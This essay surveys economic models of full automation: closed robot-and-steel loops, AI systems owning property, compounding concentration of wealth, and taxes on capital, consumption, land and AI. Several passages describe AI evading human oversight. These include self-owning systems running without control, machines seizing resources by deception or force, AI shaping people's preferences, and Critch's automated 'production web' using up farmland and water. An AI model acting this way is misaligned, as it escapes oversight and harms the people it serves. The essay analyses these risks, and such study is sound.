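The economy of robots and steel is a loop of this kind. The robot makers keep about 47 of every 125 robots they make and trade the other 78 to the steel mills for all the steel the mills make. Each industry pays for what it needs with what it makes, so no money has to come from outside.

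A real loop would also need chips, power, spare parts and thousands of other things. Alexander says he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form a closed loop like this, but adds that it would only have to happen once. Somebody owns the ore and the land, too. If the owner is a person, they will want payment in something they can use, so the loop would still have to produce something for a human customer.

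Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, gives a more general version that treats people and machines alike as entities that supply work and absorb resources. People absorb food, and machines absorb electricity and repairs. The total absorbed by people and machines must equal total output.

Suppose output is 100 and the upkeep of the machines takes 60. The other 40 can be consumed by people or invested in more machines. If it is invested, the number of machines rises until scarce land and energy limit output to just enough for their upkeep. Markets clear in both cases. In another talk from 2018, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand.

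Some evidence suggests that AI systems would trade without being told to. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents that needed energy to keep operating and had no economic instructions produced things, exchanged resources, gave each other temporary support and negotiated over opportunities. But the researchers created the scarcity and the need for energy, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether anybody would set up such an economy outside a laboratory.

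### Why anyone would build one

Alexander's own objection starts from history. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. The next ones sold to companies that sold to people, and so on. A rich person could pay for a closed loop of mines and robot factories, but would have little reason to want one.

He makes a similar argument about ownership. People invested in the first companies, so even if those companies invest in others, which invest in others again, the chain should end with human shareholders. He isn't sure this is right, and asks his readers if it is.

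Company income eventually reaches people as long as people keep some of the shares and companies pay out what they earn. Suppose two companies each own 90 percent of the other and people own the remaining 10 percent of both. If one company pays out 100, people receive 10 and the other company receives 90. When that company pays out its 90, people receive 9 more, then 8.1 in the next round, and their payments eventually add up to 100. But if the cross-held shares carry votes, the companies control 90 percent of the votes and can decide never to pay out anything. If they bought the last 10 percent, no human would have a claim on either of them.

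Alexander sees three ways in which an economy might still gradually leave people out. One is that a loop could form by accident. He mentions two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was listed at more than $20 million. That loop changed only a price on a website. An accidental loop of mines and factories would have to cover its costs every year, and its owners would have to keep overlooking, or not mind, that it never paid them.

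Small mismatches could also add up. In an invented example, a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer. If each layer serves 99 percent of what the next one wants, the mine serves only about 37 percent of what the customer wants. Alexander's example of a mismatch is a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. Losses normally correct such mismatches, because a company that buys useless things has less money to buy them with next year. But the platforms might make a profit, so losses might not correct this one.

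Finally, people might create machine-run organizations on purpose. A philanthropist could endow an automated charity that pays for mathematical research forever. If it held 0.1 percent of the economy's wealth, about 0.1 percent of the economy would serve mathematics instead of people. Alexander expects such organizations to matter only in proportion to their wealth, so their influence would grow only if their wealth grew faster than everyone else's.

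### AI systems that own property

An AI system that owned property would not need a philanthropist to fund it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. This would not require legal ownership, because a system can control money without any legal right to it.

Alexander describes a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and keeps a little of each fare to pay anyone who will supply the computing it needs. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running as long as it had drivers, passengers and somebody willing to rent it a computer. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, similarly argues that automated payments and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement by themselves) make it possible for a system to operate indefinitely without human oversight.

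Papers disagree about whether machines should be allowed to own property. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving AI agents their own digital identities, wallets and assets to make them economic peers of humans. *The Robot Economy* (2018) argues that there is no justification for giving robots property rights and would let them operate only under contracts, although it says they could be buyers.

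Korinek lists several ways machines could gain command of resources. Somebody could legally give them an initial endowment, or they could legally accumulate wealth because they are more productive or more patient than people. They could also take resources illegally, by outwitting people or using force. Computer viruses already take computing power without owning anything or being conscious.

### Whether firms that never pay their owners would take over

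A few self-owned companies would not make an economy of machines trading with machines. The argument that they would spread is an argument about selection, and Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, states it most fully. He assumes that firms grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they retain:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear of capital − taxes

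Under full automation, firms pay no wages. A firm that also pays its owners nothing can reinvest more, so Pueyo expects firms without effective owners, or owned only by other firms, to outcompete the rest. The only demand left would be firms' demand for investment goods, which "would serve no purpose". He compares people who still drew profits from such firms to parasites, and thinks their position would be unstable. Patel similarly argues that the AI systems that accumulate most will probably be those that save a lot and have little interest in human services.

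Suppose two companies in the economy of robots and steel start at the same size. One reinvests all its income and grows by 25 percent a year. The other pays a fifth of its income to its human owners and grows by 20 percent a year. After 50 years, the first company is almost eight times as large as the second. But the second company and its yearly payments are about 9,100 times as large as they were at the start, so its owners are very rich even though their share of the economy has shrunk.

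That is too generous to the owners, because land and energy would run out long before then. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If people are paid a fifth of income, their disempowerment is only relative unless the larger companies buy up the land that grows food or the energy that heats homes.

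Pueyo's scenario also depends on governments leaving markets almost entirely alone. A tax on retained earnings, or a law requiring firms to pay dividends, would remove much of the advantage of having no owners. Such a law would be hard to keep in place if companies could move to countries without one.

In a more worrying version, companies never refuse to pay anyone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of automated companies in materials, construction and utilities that trade with each other ever faster. Companies that automate their management negotiate better deals, so others automate theirs too. Countries with loose rules boom, so strict countries relax theirs. People receive cheap goods, but even the companies' directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Eventually the companies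 use up the farmland and water that people need.

This story requires shareholders who can't check what their automated company is doing, or who tolerate it because a rival company does the same. A company that did what its shareholders wanted could make the same trades at the same speed and still pay them the proceeds. I find this story more plausible than a race between companies that pay dividends and companies that don't, because it requires no change in who legally owns anything.

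### Whether an economy without consumers is a bubble

*The Autofac Era*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, predicts the opposite of Alexander's economy. Its title comes from a 1955 Philip K. Dick story about self-reproducing factories that never stop delivering consumer goods. The essay assumes that AI systems will for some time be tools without motives of their own, not even a motive to stay switched on. Demand would therefore still come only from people, and states would pay them an income to keep the consumer economy going.

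A commenter under the essay raised Alexander's scenario. The reply was that there is no good reason to automate consumption, and that when part of an economy starts to serve only itself, it collapses and people call it a bubble. It left open whether an economy that was entirely a bubble could sustain itself.

The comparison holds if the owners are people. At an interest rate of 25 percent, a payment of 931 in ten years is worth 100 today, but a payment that never comes is worth nothing, however fast the company grows. Human shareholders would have a reason to sell, or to demand their money, once they realised that the company would never pay them.

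But a bubble bursts because people try to sell their assets and find too few buyers. An AI system that owned itself and wanted only to expand would never try to sell. The mines and robots would also be real, unlike the profits that investors imagine in an ordinary bubble. Another commenter similarly argued that desires to expand, to control more or to win an arms race are enough to keep an economy running.

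So the loop needs an owner who wants it to continue. The owner could be an AI system, or a person who likes to watch their wealth grow and never spends it.

### Who receives an AI worker's pay

Suppose an AI system can do a day's work that customers value at 100. The computing costs 60, including a normal return on the chips, and that 60 goes to whoever owns the chips and the power stations. Who gets the other 40 depends on how scarce the system is.

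| Situation | Who receives the 40 |
|---|---|
| One developer controls the only system that can do the work | The developer, as a licence fee |
| One company has its own copy and its rivals have none | The company's owners |
| The AI owns itself and nobody can copy it or match it | The AI |
| Anyone can run an equally good system | The customers, because the price falls to 60 |

In the last situation, giving the AI legal ownership of itself would change very little. It would collect 60 and spend 60 on computing.

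Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy whose workers are ems, computer emulations of particular human brains. An em owned by someone else earns money for its owner, while a free em, which owns itself, pays for its hardware and keeps whatever is left. But if ems can be copied without restriction, their numbers grow until their wage barely covers the cost of running them, as in Hanson's earlier work on machine wages. Free and owned ems would then live on about the same amount.

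To become rich, an AI worker would need to own something whose returns its copies could not compete away, such as land, a patent or shares bought early. AI systems are therefore more likely to become a large group of buyers if they accumulate property than if the law merely lets them keep their wages.

According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek sees technology companies such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible examples of such agents today. They absorb increasing resources to maintain and improve themselves, including the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. But these companies still have human shareholders, and advertisers who want human customers.

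### What the standard models leave out

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has also criticised economists for assuming that full automation would change the numbers in their models but not the structure. In most of those models, people own the capital, and production exists to satisfy human preferences. He argues that if AI systems owned capital and had goals, their spending should probably count as consumption. He also thinks the distinction between capital and labour might break down, since an AI system can be copied like a machine but learn and make decisions like a worker.

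Human preferences might not stay fixed either. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants by pointing out consequences or offering something new, and Kulveit suggests that advanced AI might have a similar influence over adults. People could then keep buying things, and be counted as satisfied customers, while companies decided what they wanted. Property also depends on power, since a share certificate is a database entry that has value only while a government is able and willing to enforce it.

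Kulveit illustrates the danger with a model that relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. This is too pessimistic as a general verdict, because the chance is much higher when assumptions tend to be right or wrong together, and many conclusions still hold when one assumption is wrong.

Growth in an AK economy depends on how much machines produce and how much of that output their owners reinvest. If the owners were AI systems with the same saving rate, growth would be the same, and so would the wage of a person who competes with a machine. Kulveit's criticism applies most strongly where a model moves from "capital receives the income" to "people receive the income". Most models in this field include that step without justification.

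### What output would measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts the goods that consumers buy and firms invest in. It leaves out what firms use up in production, to avoid double counting. In an economy of machines, GDP therefore depends heavily on whether the accounts treat a machine as a thing or a person.

Suppose machines do all the work and produce 60 units of power and repairs for themselves and 40 units of new machines.

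| | If machines are property | If machines are legal persons |
|---|---|---|
| Power and repairs (60) | A cost of production, which GDP leaves out | Consumption, which GDP includes |
| New machines (40) | Investment | Investment |
| GDP | 40 | 100 |
| Labour share | 0% | As much as 100% |

The two columns describe the same physical economy. If statisticians treated the machines' earnings as wages, they could report a labour share of 100 percent in an economy with no human workers. In the interview with Patel, the three discuss how GDP would count a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to other stars and builds copies of itself. Imas says the answer depends completely on the accounting.

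GDP would be an even worse guide to welfare. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case of an immensely rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious and nobody's welfare matters morally, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Its markets could clear and its output could grow for centuries without benefiting anyone.

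Whether an economy of AI workers would be like this depends on what the workers are. Alexander introduced the ascended economy in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), where he expected competition to strip ems of everything human until they were cogs in a machine. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that Alexander valued leisure so highly that he could not see people absorbed in their work as conscious or morally important. Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson took it for granted that ems are as human as anyone else, and so wrote very little about what would happen to biological people.

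Even if those people kept a small share of the economy, its size could be a misleading guide to how much they could buy. Pueyo reports Bostrom's argument that a tiny share of an astronomically large GDP would still be a fortune. Pueyo answers that it might buy very little if the growth were mostly in online services while food stayed scarce. If a person's income rose a thousandfold and the price of food rose two-thousandfold, they could buy half as much food as before. GDP alone would show a boom, but statisticians could detect the loss by measuring human consumption separately and using the prices of what people need.

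## How ownership would concentrate

Even if humans keep owning all the machines, most people may own very few. Wages spread income fairly widely because most adults can work, but shares, buildings and equipment belong mainly to a small part of the population. Once wages are gone, people's incomes are as unequal as their property.

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to concentrate across generations until a war, a spendthrift heir or strong redistribution interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

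### How wages have limited inequality

The first section's example economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to capital. Suppose the richest tenth of people own 80 percent of the machines and earn 10 percent of the wages. The table shows what happens to this group when the number of machines quadruples.

| | Output | Capital income | Return per machine (start = 100) | Richest tenth's share of all income |
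|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| Four times the machines, elasticity 0.5 | 143 | 20 | 13 | 20% |
| Four times the machines, perfect substitutes | 220 | 160 | 100 | 61% |

In the middle row, the owners have halved their combined income by investing, and total wages have doubled. Each owner still had a reason to invest, because one more machine barely changes the return on the others. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own the oases in a desert. Any one of them gains by digging another oasis, but if they all dig, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less.

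In the bottom row, machines no longer need workers to produce anything, so adding machines doesn't reduce the return on machines or raise wages. The richest tenth receive most of the income, although they own the same fraction of the machines as before.

The past looks more like the middle row. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's main contrary evidence was that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the mid-20th century, yet capital's share of income dipped instead of rising. But both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found the opposite pattern when he left out housing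 and properly accounted for depreciation and prices.

### Does capital's share have to reach 100 percent?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income may stop rising well short of 100 percent. If machines remain even slightly imperfect substitutes for workers, capital has to outgrow labour forever to take all the income. Owners will keep adding machines only as long as the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Albrecht suggests 30 percent a year for the loss of value, because AI equipment becomes obsolete so fast, and 3 percent for waiting. If the return falls below 33 percent, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

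He is right that the condition has to hold at every level of capital, and scarce land or energy could easily break it. But obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than he suggests, because it stops accumulation only if a chip's earnings fall about as fast as its price. Suppose a chip costs 100 and earns 30 a year, less than the required 33 percent. If cheaper new chips reduce its value by 30 percent, an equally good chip will cost 70 next year, and a buyer who still earns 30 from it will get a return of 43 percent.

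*Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share* (2021) gives conditions under which labour's share of income goes to zero. Machines must be able to reproduce themselves, and the way people divide their spending must become stable as they get richer. Only some households need to be patient enough to keep the economy's saving rate above zero, and the rest can spend everything they earn.

Albrecht also treats labour's share as a measure of inequality, which he admits is a big assumption. If ten households each owned a tenth of the machines and nobody worked, labour's share would be zero and incomes would be equal. A falling labour share doesn't have to mean lower wages either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at some level of the labour share. While the share is above that level, automation raises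 wages even as it reduces labour's share.

Inequality under full automation therefore depends on who owns the capital at the start, and on whether some owners' capital grows faster than others'.

### Who owns capital now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the United States:

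| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | Probably well over 0.9 |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. The wealthiest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that belong to households, and the bottom half hold 1 percent.

If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, and all income came from wealth, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation. Company shares should gain much more, and new private companies built around AI may gain most of all. Trammell and Patel use a Gini coefficient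 of 0.95 as an example of where income inequality might settle.

The distribution of ownership would settle only if everyone faced the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return.

### Two owners who save differently

Suppose two people each own capital worth 100 and earn 10 percent a year on it. The first saves 90 percent of her income and the second saves 60 percent, so her capital grows by 9 percent a year and his by 6 percent. With continuous compounding, the ratio of her wealth to his after t years is

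e^((0.09 − 0.06)t)

She owns 95 percent of the total when this ratio reaches 19, which takes ln 19 / 0.03, or about 98 years. (If they receive their income once a year instead, it takes about 105 years.)

| Years | Her share of their wealth | Her yearly consumption | His yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 25 | 68% | 9 | 18 |
| 46 | 80% | 63 | 63 |
| 98 | 95% | 6,770 | 1,430 |

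For the first 46 years, he consumes more than she does, even as his share of the wealth shrinks. By year 98 his share is close to zero, yet he consumes about 358 times as much as he did at the start.

In an economy that needs workers, her saving would push down the return on capital and raise wages, and he could save part of those wages. In an AK economy, the return stays at 10 percent however much she accumulates. Ownership would concentrate more slowly if the return were lower. If scarce land and energy eventually brought it down to 2 percent, and the two kept saving the same fractions of their income, her share would take about 490 years to rise from 50 to 95 percent.

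People who persistently save a larger fraction of their income than others will eventually be among the richest, however much wealth they start with. The rich have historically saved a larger fraction than the poor, but ownership would concentrate even without this pattern.

### Higher returns for large investors

If the owner who saves 90 percent also earns a return of 12 percent instead of 10, it takes her 61 years instead of 98 to own 95 percent of the wealth. Piketty documented that among American universities, the largest endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. A large fund can afford better managers and has access to more kinds of investment.

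Private companies may widen the gap between large and small investors. In the United States, their share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. A growing part of many companies' value is technology that outsiders cannot easily assess, and explaining it publicly would help competitors. Large investors can do their own research before buying a stake, but small ones can't, so they offer less. Companies list their shares mainly to reach a larger pool of savings, which would add little if a few people owned nearly everything.

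Today private companies create new fortunes because their founders and early employees own part of the business. That slows the concentration of wealth across generations, even though it makes each generation more unequal. If AI systems start the companies instead, the owners of those systems receive the founders' stakes.

Better AI might narrow the gap in returns between large and small investors by making private technology easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Trammell and Patel don't know which effect will be stronger, but they doubt that small investors will ever earn higher returns than large ones.

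Differences in attitudes to risk can also concentrate ownership, even when everyone has the same opportunities. For example, an investment that each year either gains 60 percent or loses 50 percent, with equal chances, gains 5 percent on average. But an owner who puts all her wealth into it has only 1.6 × 0.5 = 80 percent of that wealth left after one good year and one bad year. If she instead invests a sixth of her wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash, she ends up with 1.1 × 0.917 = 101 percent. A sixth is the fraction given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate, people who invest roughly by this rule almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, while more cautious investors fall behind and most reckless ones go broke.

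### Inheritance without wages

When most people work, wages soften the effect of inheritance. Suppose one heir's property brings in 20,000 a year and another's brings in 5,000. If each also earns 60,000 in wages, their incomes are 80,000 and 65,000. Without wages, the first heir has four times the income of the second.

An heir's wealth would then depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. Education, connections and inherited talent would matter far less. The young would also have to wait longer for their money. People now save for retirement out of their wages, but without wages the young would depend on gifts from their parents. Trammell and Patel suggest that if people lived much longer and kept their property until they died, a person might be orders of magnitude richer in the last two or three decades of life than in the years before.

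Family fortunes have often ended because an heir spent them. Under full automation, such an heir and all later generations would have no wages to rebuild the fortune, so rich families would have a strong reason to restrict what heirs can spend. Some already use trusts for this. Charitable foundations could grow for the same reason. American law generally requires a foundation to spend at least 5 percent of its assets a year, but one earning a 25 percent return could meet that requirement and still grow by 20 percent.

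### When fortunes are also lost

In Trammell and Patel's model, the wealth gap between owners grows without limit because nothing wipes out their fortunes. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo study an economy in which people do lose fortunes in *Uneven Growth* (2022), and find that wealth can then settle into a stable distribution.

In the simplest version of their model, each household has the same chance p of losing everything in a given year. This could represent a failed business, a spendthrift heir or a death without a bequest. A household that loses everything still earns wages and starts saving again. Moll and colleagues find that the return on wealth must settle at

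r = ρ + p × η × a

where ρ is impatience, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and a is capital's share of income after depreciation. Between losses, a household's wealth, counting the value of its future wages, grows at the rate p × a.

Total wealth is constant in this version, so the wealth that some households lose must be replaced. Households that start again replace part of it by saving from their wages, and growth in surviving fortunes replaces the rest. The larger capital's share of income, the more those fortunes must grow. If 4.5 percent of households lose everything each year, surviving fortunes grow by 0.9 percent a year when capital's share is 20 percent, and by about 4 percent when it is 90 percent.

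Faster growth makes the largest fortunes larger. Among households with the same wage, wealth follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few households hold much of the total. The formulas give the share held by the richest 1 percent.

| Capital's share of income after depreciation | Wealth of the richest 1 percent, counting future wages |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% |

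At 100 percent automation, wealth has no stable distribution. The lower rows go far beyond the degree of automation that Moll and colleagues study, and this simple model produces much less inequality than exists today, so the direction is more informative than the numbers. But the model shows why Trammell and Patel's result needs full automation, because the loss of fortunes spreads wealth out only if people who have nothing can rebuild wealth from their earnings.

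For the United States, Moll and colleagues use a more detailed version of the model, in which some people invest in risky businesses and others hold only safe bonds. They raise capital's share from its 1980 level of 34.5 percent to its 2014 level of 42.8 percent. In the long run, the incomes of the poorer half fall by 5 to 10 percent, while those of the top 0.1 percent rise by 55 percent. The model accounts for roughly 70 percent of the actual increase in inequality at the top, but it cannot explain why the increase happened so fast.

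Average wages barely change because the return on capital rises. In the simple version of the model, the same automation makes the economy about 2.5 percent more productive but raises the return on capital from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, which absorbs slightly more than the entire gain. Caselli and Manning's result that better technology must raise average wages assumes a constant interest rate. It doesn't hold here because people need a higher return to rebuild fortunes faster.

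In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) also finds that concentration can stop. In his simulation, some households persistently earn more on their wealth than others, and new households with little wealth gradually replace old ones. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, lower than the American figure today. But wage earners in the simulation prevent runaway concentration by continuing to buy shares with their savings, and full automation would remove this check.

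### How fast automation happens

Wages also affect ownership through workers' savings. Suppose capitalists' wealth grows by 5 percent a year, while workers' wealth would grow by only 2 percent on its own because they earn lower returns. To keep up, workers have to save enough of their wages to add another 3 percent to their wealth each year. If the wages they save each year equal 3 percent of capitalists' wealth, the two groups can own equal amounts indefinitely. If saved wages fall to 0.3 percent of capitalists' wealth and stay there, workers end up with about 9 percent of the total. If wages stop, workers' share gradually falls toward zero.

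Workers' share of ownership therefore depends on whether their wages keep pace with capitalists' wealth as automation spreads. If wages grew by 4 percent a year forever while capitalists' wealth grew by 5 percent, workers' share would shrink toward zero.

Slow automation can leave workers with a lasting share of ownership, much as it preserves labour's share of income in Korinek and Suh's model. Wages still make up more than half of American income, but that may not last, because AI could make automation much faster than it has been.

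### Countries that start with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have plenty of workers who lack modern equipment, so an imported machine can add a lot to output. Under full automation, a machine would produce the same amount however many workers a country had. Trammell and Patel conclude that, to a first approximation, each country's income per person would stay proportional to the capital it started with. If one country begins with ten times as much capital per person as another, and both save the same fraction of income and earn the same return, it will still have ten times as much however rich they become.

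Natural resources might help some poor countries catch up, and American companies are already building data centres in Gulf states because of their oil. But even if the poorest countries owned all of the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5 percent of world income from them. In practice, foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

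Building robot factories in a poor country would raise its output, but the income would go to whoever owned the factories. Wossnig's simulation shows how ownership can move abroad even in a rich country, such as the United Kingdom, that uses AI belonging to foreign companies. The country pays licence fees equal to about an eighth of its output, and the foreign owners use their income to buy its capital, eventually holding about 70 percent of it. If the fees grow as AI spreads, the foreign owners end up with almost all of the capital. Wossnig presents these results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts, but they suggest that starting rich would not protect a country that owned little of the AI it used.

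### Whether a smaller share would matter

Patel, introducing his essay with Trammell, predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why someone with a million dollars and a nice apartment should mind that another person owns the Andromeda galaxy. He would gladly live in a world where other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and did not age. The economist Tom Holden similarly objects that inequality of consumption matters, rather than inequality of wealth.

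The example of the two savers partly supports them. The man whose share fell to 5 percent could afford far more than at the start, and for decades he consumed more than the woman who was overtaking him. But he started with capital worth 100. The quarter of Americans who own nothing would have no capital income to grow, so without wages they would depend entirely on support from others.

A smaller share also means getting less of anything in fixed supply. Suppose the two savers rent 100 beaches between them, in proportion to what each spends on consumption. At the start, the saver whose share is shrinking gets 80. By year 98 he gets about 17, although he can buy 358 times as many machine-made goods as he could at the start. If the fixed resource is the land that grows food, a shrinking share could be dangerous even when total output is rising.

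Political influence is partly a contest of the same kind. Mowshowitz thinks this is the best argument against extreme inequality, because very large fortunes can buy power over elections, officials and the news. The owners could use that power to block taxes that might have limited their fortunes.

But he objects mainly to the premises. He agrees that ownership would concentrate if people remained the main owners, made sensible investment decisions and could rely on the law to protect property of any size. He doubts that any of these conditions would hold once AI systems were far more capable than people. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who points out that property rights have not historically survived changes this large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, compares relying on property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

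This objection is strongest over long periods. The two savers took 98 years to reach a division of 95 to 5, and a single confiscation, revolution or loss of control over the machines in that time would make the calculation no longer apply. People who own nothing would gain from such an event only if whoever took the machines chose to share what the machines produced.

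## How people without wages could be paid

People who have no wages and own no machines need another source of income. A government can tax the machines' owners and pay everyone else, or it can distribute ownership of the machines. These methods differ in how much they slow growth and in whether wealth keeps concentrating.

### Paying everyone half of average income

Suppose capital earns 25 percent a year, which comes to 100 per person. A few people own all the capital. They reinvest 80 percent of their after-tax income, and everyone else spends whatever they receive. Without a tax, the economy grows by 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent a year.

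When machines produce everything, all income is capital income. If that income averages 100 per person, a 50 percent tax on it, shared out equally, pays each person 50, before allowing for reinvestment.

But the tax leaves the owners with only 50, so they reinvest 40 instead of 80, and growth drops to 10 percent. People still get half of average income each year, but the average rises far more slowly. A better-designed tax could not prevent most of this slowdown. If people receive half of all income and spend it, at most half remains to reinvest, so growth cannot exceed 12.5 percent even if the owners consume nothing. If the government exempted reinvested income, it would need a rate of 83 percent to raise the same 50, because owners who reinvest 40 of every 100 would owe tax on only the other 60.

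The next table compares several taxes, ignoring any limits on land and energy.

| Tax | What a person without property can buy in the first year | Growth | What the same person can buy 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on capital income | 50 | 10% | 872 |
| 25% on capital income | 25 | 15% | 1,655 |
| 10% on capital income | 10 | 18% | 1,434 |
| 100% on consumption | 10 | 20% | 2,374 |

The 25 percent tax pays more than the 50 percent tax from year 16, so even people who own nothing have a reason to oppose very high rates.

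### Why a flat tax on spending doesn't slow growth

A consumption tax of 100 percent doubles the price of everything people buy. In the example, it raises 20 per person in the first year. Everyone receives 20, but they pay half of it back in tax when they spend it, so the payment buys goods worth 10.

Because the consumption tax applies equally to spending now and spending later, it doesn't discourage saving. An owner with 100 can buy goods worth 50 today. If she invests the money instead, she has 125 next year and can buy goods worth 62.5, so waiting still earns her 25 percent. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that return to 12.5 percent.

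Today a consumption tax discourages work because it reduces what a wage can buy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that this disincentive disappears in an AK economy where nobody works. A constant consumption tax there has the same effect as a single levy on the wealth people hold when the tax begins. A rate of 100 percent is like taking half of that wealth, and a rate of 900 percent is like taking nine tenths. As the rate rises without limit, everyone's consumption becomes equal and growth stays the same.

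A real government can raise a consumption tax only so far, because people would evade it or replace taxed goods with things they make at home. Korinek and Lockwood find that once a government reaches that limit, it should add some tax on capital income, because a small one redistributes money while barely distorting saving.

A consumption tax can only share out what people consume. In the example, consumption averages 20 per person, so no tax rate could fund goods worth 50 for everyone.

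A flat tax on spending also doesn't stop wealth from concentrating. In the previous section's example, the more patient saver increased her capital by 9 percent a year and the other saver increased his by 6 percent. The tax changes neither rate. The equal payments slow concentration if people save part of them, but Trammell and Patel conclude that wealth still ends up completely concentrated. Everyone might then consume similar amounts while one family owned nearly every factory. To prevent this, they argue, the tax people can expect to pay over time has to be a larger fraction of a large fortune than of a small one.

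### Taxing capital, inheritances and land

When production needs workers, a tax on capital makes the economy smaller but doesn't permanently slow its growth. Owners invest less, so machines become scarcer relative to workers and each machine earns more before tax. Eventually investing is worthwhile again, and growth returns to the rate determined by technological progress.

In an AK economy, the return on machines doesn't rise when they are scarcer. It stays at 25 percent before tax, and the tax takes part of it every year, so the loss compounds. With the 50 percent tax in the table, the economy after 30 years is about a fourteenth the size it would have been without the tax.

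Trammell and Patel would tax capital heavily anyway, because they see almost no other way to limit inequality. The tax would have to be progressive. A flat 50 percent tax on both savers' incomes would cut the growth rates of their fortunes to 4.5 and 3 percent, so the saver whose fortune grows faster would still own 95 percent of their combined wealth after 196 years instead of 98. A tax of one third on her income and nothing on the other saver's would let both fortunes grow by 6 percent, keeping their shares of the wealth constant.

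Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. If the government confiscates any shortfall, this amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit. They add that a maximum on spending might also be necessary, to keep people from using up assets that they and their descendants will have to live on.

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they had saved for a longer life. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

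The rate needed depends on how often people die. If the two savers' estates passed to heirs every 30 years, a 59 percent tax on hers and none on his would keep the families level. If the estates passed to heirs once a century, the rate on hers would have to be 95 percent.

A tax on land neither slows growth nor drives anything abroad. But it can't take more than the land earns, because then nobody would want to own the land. Resource owners receive only about 5 percent of income today, which is too little to limit inequality, though it could prevent poverty. If output per person grew to 20 times its present level, 5 percent of it, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income.

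Korinek and Lockwood would extend the same treatment to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can copy, and to monopoly profits. Such income can be hard to tell apart from a fair reward for past risk. For example, somebody may have spent a great deal to find a rare earth deposit, even though the deposit itself is natural.

### Taxing robots, tokens and AI from abroad

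Several politicians and executives have proposed taxing AI itself instead of capital in general, and Wossnig lists some of the proposals from 2026. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban suggested a charge on each token, a small unit of text that AI models process. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10 percent surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models.

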